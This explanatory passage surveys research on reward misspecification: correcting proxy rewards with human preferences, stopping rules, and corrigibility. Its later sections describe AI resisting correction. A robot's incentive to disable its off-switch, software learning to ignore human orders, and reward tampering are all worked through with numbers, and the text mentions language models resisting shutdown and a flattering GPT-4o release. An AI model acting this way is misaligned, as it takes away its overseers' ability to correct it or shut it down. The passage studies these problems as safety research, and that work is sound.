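People can often judge which of two outcomes is better without measuring any feature. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to correct a reward that a designer has already written. Their method keeps the proxy and adds a learned correction g, which starts at zero:

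repaired reward = proxy + g

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and collect people's preferences between pairs of results, one from each.
3. Refit g, a neural network, to all the preferences collected so far.

The fit includes two penalties. If the proxy ranked a pair of results as people did, the first keeps the correction near zero for both. If the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, the second keeps the correction near zero for the result people preferred, so the fit mostly lowers the other result's score. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

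Suppose the courier company's software can choose among four delivery plans.

| Plan | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Run red lights | 10 | −5 |
| Use quiet streets | 8 | 9 |
| Current practice (reference) | 4 | 4 |
| Combine loads | 3 | 12 |

The software first chooses to run red lights. People prefer current practice, so the correction lowers the score for running red lights below 4, and the software switches to quiet streets. One comparison has replaced a harmful result with a good one. People also prefer quiet streets to current practice, but the reward already ranks quiet streets higher, so the correction stops changing and the software never tries combining loads. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give similar examples of both outcomes. They prove that one comparison can be enough in a case where comparing random pairs of n options would take n/2 comparisons on average, and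 they show that the method can beat the reference policy without finding the best policy.

To find better options, a variant of the method sometimes compares the two policies whose comparison would be most informative. Its regret, the shortfall from the best policy added up over T rounds, is at most of the order of

C₁ · (κ√λ · W + κ√d + B·W·√d) · √(T·d)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, B and W limit the size of the features and their true weights, κ depends on how close to certain people's choices can be, λ is a setting of the fit, and C₁ ≥ 1 determines how readily the method leaves the usual comparison. The important part is √T, because it means that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. With 100 times as many rounds, the limit on the average is about a tenth as large.

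This bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it covers a feature that the proxy omits but not one that the designers never thought to list. It also does not apply to the main experiments, which set C₁ to 0 and so switch off the extra comparisons. For that setting, a separate theorem guarantees that a policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy if people's preferences contain no errors, every possible pair of results gets a label, and the repaired reward fits all the labels. Under these conditions the policy does no harm relative to the reference policy, but real preferences contain errors.

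Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations and compared it with five alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch and optimising the original proxy with a penalty like the one in *Correlated Proxies*.

| Setting | Comparisons per round | Result after two corrections | Longer training on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Better than all alternatives | True reward rose further |
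| Glucose | 1,521 | Better than all alternatives | True reward eventually fell |
| Traffic | 361 | Level with learning from scratch | Same or better |
| Tomato-watering grid | 361 | Better than all alternatives | Not reported |

In all four settings, the method produced a better policy than the reference. It worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the comparisons seem to matter more than the quality of the reference. It did not work well in the grid when the starting proxy was a random network, which suggests that the designer's incomplete reward contributes useful information.

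After 1,800 comparisons in the grid, a reward learned from scratch gave credit every time the agent entered a square with a tomato, whereas the true reward counted only the first visit. The agent found one tomato and stayed there. In 2025, Cao and colleagues published a related method that also adds a correction to a proxy, but it compares results only from the policy being trained. In the grid, that policy headed for a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, so the comparisons gave little information about the tomatoes elsewhere.

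The experiments favour the method in one respect, because a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, so the simulated raters always took the omitted feature into account. Real raters may not notice it. Results in the grid also got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise, which means that a comparison raters would get right 90% of the time comes out right only 75% of the time. As the glucose result illustrates, a repaired reward is still a proxy, and stronger optimisation can expose faults that the comparisons didn't cover.

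### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The designers build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how much it has changed, and they needn't measure any feature. If true utility falls, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and start again. The rule limits the damage, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step.

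The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs only the proxy and a limit on its error, whereas Neth's needs people to notice the decline. He points out that noticing it can be hard if true utility depends on things nobody measures, and that the effects may appear late. Suppose a change in the platform's true utility takes a week to become visible. True utility starts to fall after about 6.4 days, but the designers see the first sign a week later, when it has already dropped to about 15.3, below its starting value of 16.

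A second problem is telling whether the system caused a change in true utility. A natural disaster or a hostile group can lower true utility while the system is helping, and good news can raise it while the system is doing harm. A platform can reduce this problem by keeping some users on the old ranking and comparing the two groups, though the groups may influence each other. An epidemic policy that covers a whole city has no such comparison group.

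OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update resembles Neth's rule in practice. Users could easily notice the flattery, and OpenAI could restore the earlier model. The rule protects less well against harms that build up slowly or that nobody can undo.

### Whether a system lets people stop it

Every method in this section assumes that people can still change the reward or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this as a condition for their results. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a system has a reason to meet it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give a person the chance to switch it off. If U is the value of the action, switching off is worth 0, and the person always makes the right choice, the robot's incentive to wait is

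Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 and 40% to it being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, but waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting gains it nothing.

If the person makes mistakes, this indifference can become a reason to disable the switch. When the person makes the right choice 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4 to the robot that is 60% sure, still more than acting. For a robot that is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and waiting 7.5. With these payoffs, the robot prefers waiting to acting only if its confidence that the action is good is lower than the person's accuracy, here 80%.

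A system that treats an incomplete proxy as its true goal is like the robot that is certain about its goal. The courier software gives running red lights a score of 10, so it counts an order to stop as a loss of 10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite problem, in which a robot that is too uncertain asks for permission so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

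A robot's uncertainty about what people want helps only if the robot can represent the features they care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that when robots learn a person's preferences from orders, a robot that lacks a relevant feature obeys less than it should, and one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. For example, if a dispatcher asks a van to slow down near schools and the van's software has no feature for schools, the orders look like mistakes, and the software may learn to ignore them. It may then do worse than software that obeys every order. The paper offers a partial check for missing features. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the orders so far should almost always obey the first order, since it has nothing else to fit. If it would disobey that order, it is probably missing a feature and should become more obedient.

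Carey (2017) is more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system learns an unknown reward from a person's behaviour. Carey constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the set of possible rewards remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. As a simple illustration, suppose every reward in the courier software's set gives running red lights a value of at least 4. An order to stop then can't reveal that the plan is bad, because no reward in the set allows for that. The software ignores the order because of the same omission that made its reward harmful.

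Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether a system should treat a shutdown command as evidence about its reward. It also lists an alternative in which designers change the reward so that the system is indifferent to being shut down. This doesn't require the system to learn anything from the command.

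Later work supports Carey's concern about assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a system of this kind shuts down when it should. The person must not ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the system must control its own shutdown, know what the person observes, and know the hidden variable that stands for the person's values. A system with an incomplete reward is likely to fail the last condition, but the conditions are only sufficient, so it might still behave well.

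Neth also warns that AI systems may not let people switch them off, citing his own *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Even so, he thinks ensuring shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state of the world.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task reward can influence a choice only if the options are equal on the safety rewards above it. The paper proves that no single reward can satisfy five standard requirements for a correctable agent in every environment of a class where the agent can shut down, which earns 0 for ever, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives a large constant. For example, if an agent expects to earn 1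 at each step and discounts later rewards by 10% a step, continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, but tampering that pays 2.5 a step is worth 25. Designers must specify shutdown, tampering and catastrophic actions in the safety rewards. Shutdown and tampering are much easier to specify than every harm a task might cause, because they are nearly the same in every task. The priority order preserves people's ability to shut the agent down, but someone still has to notice the harm in time to do so.
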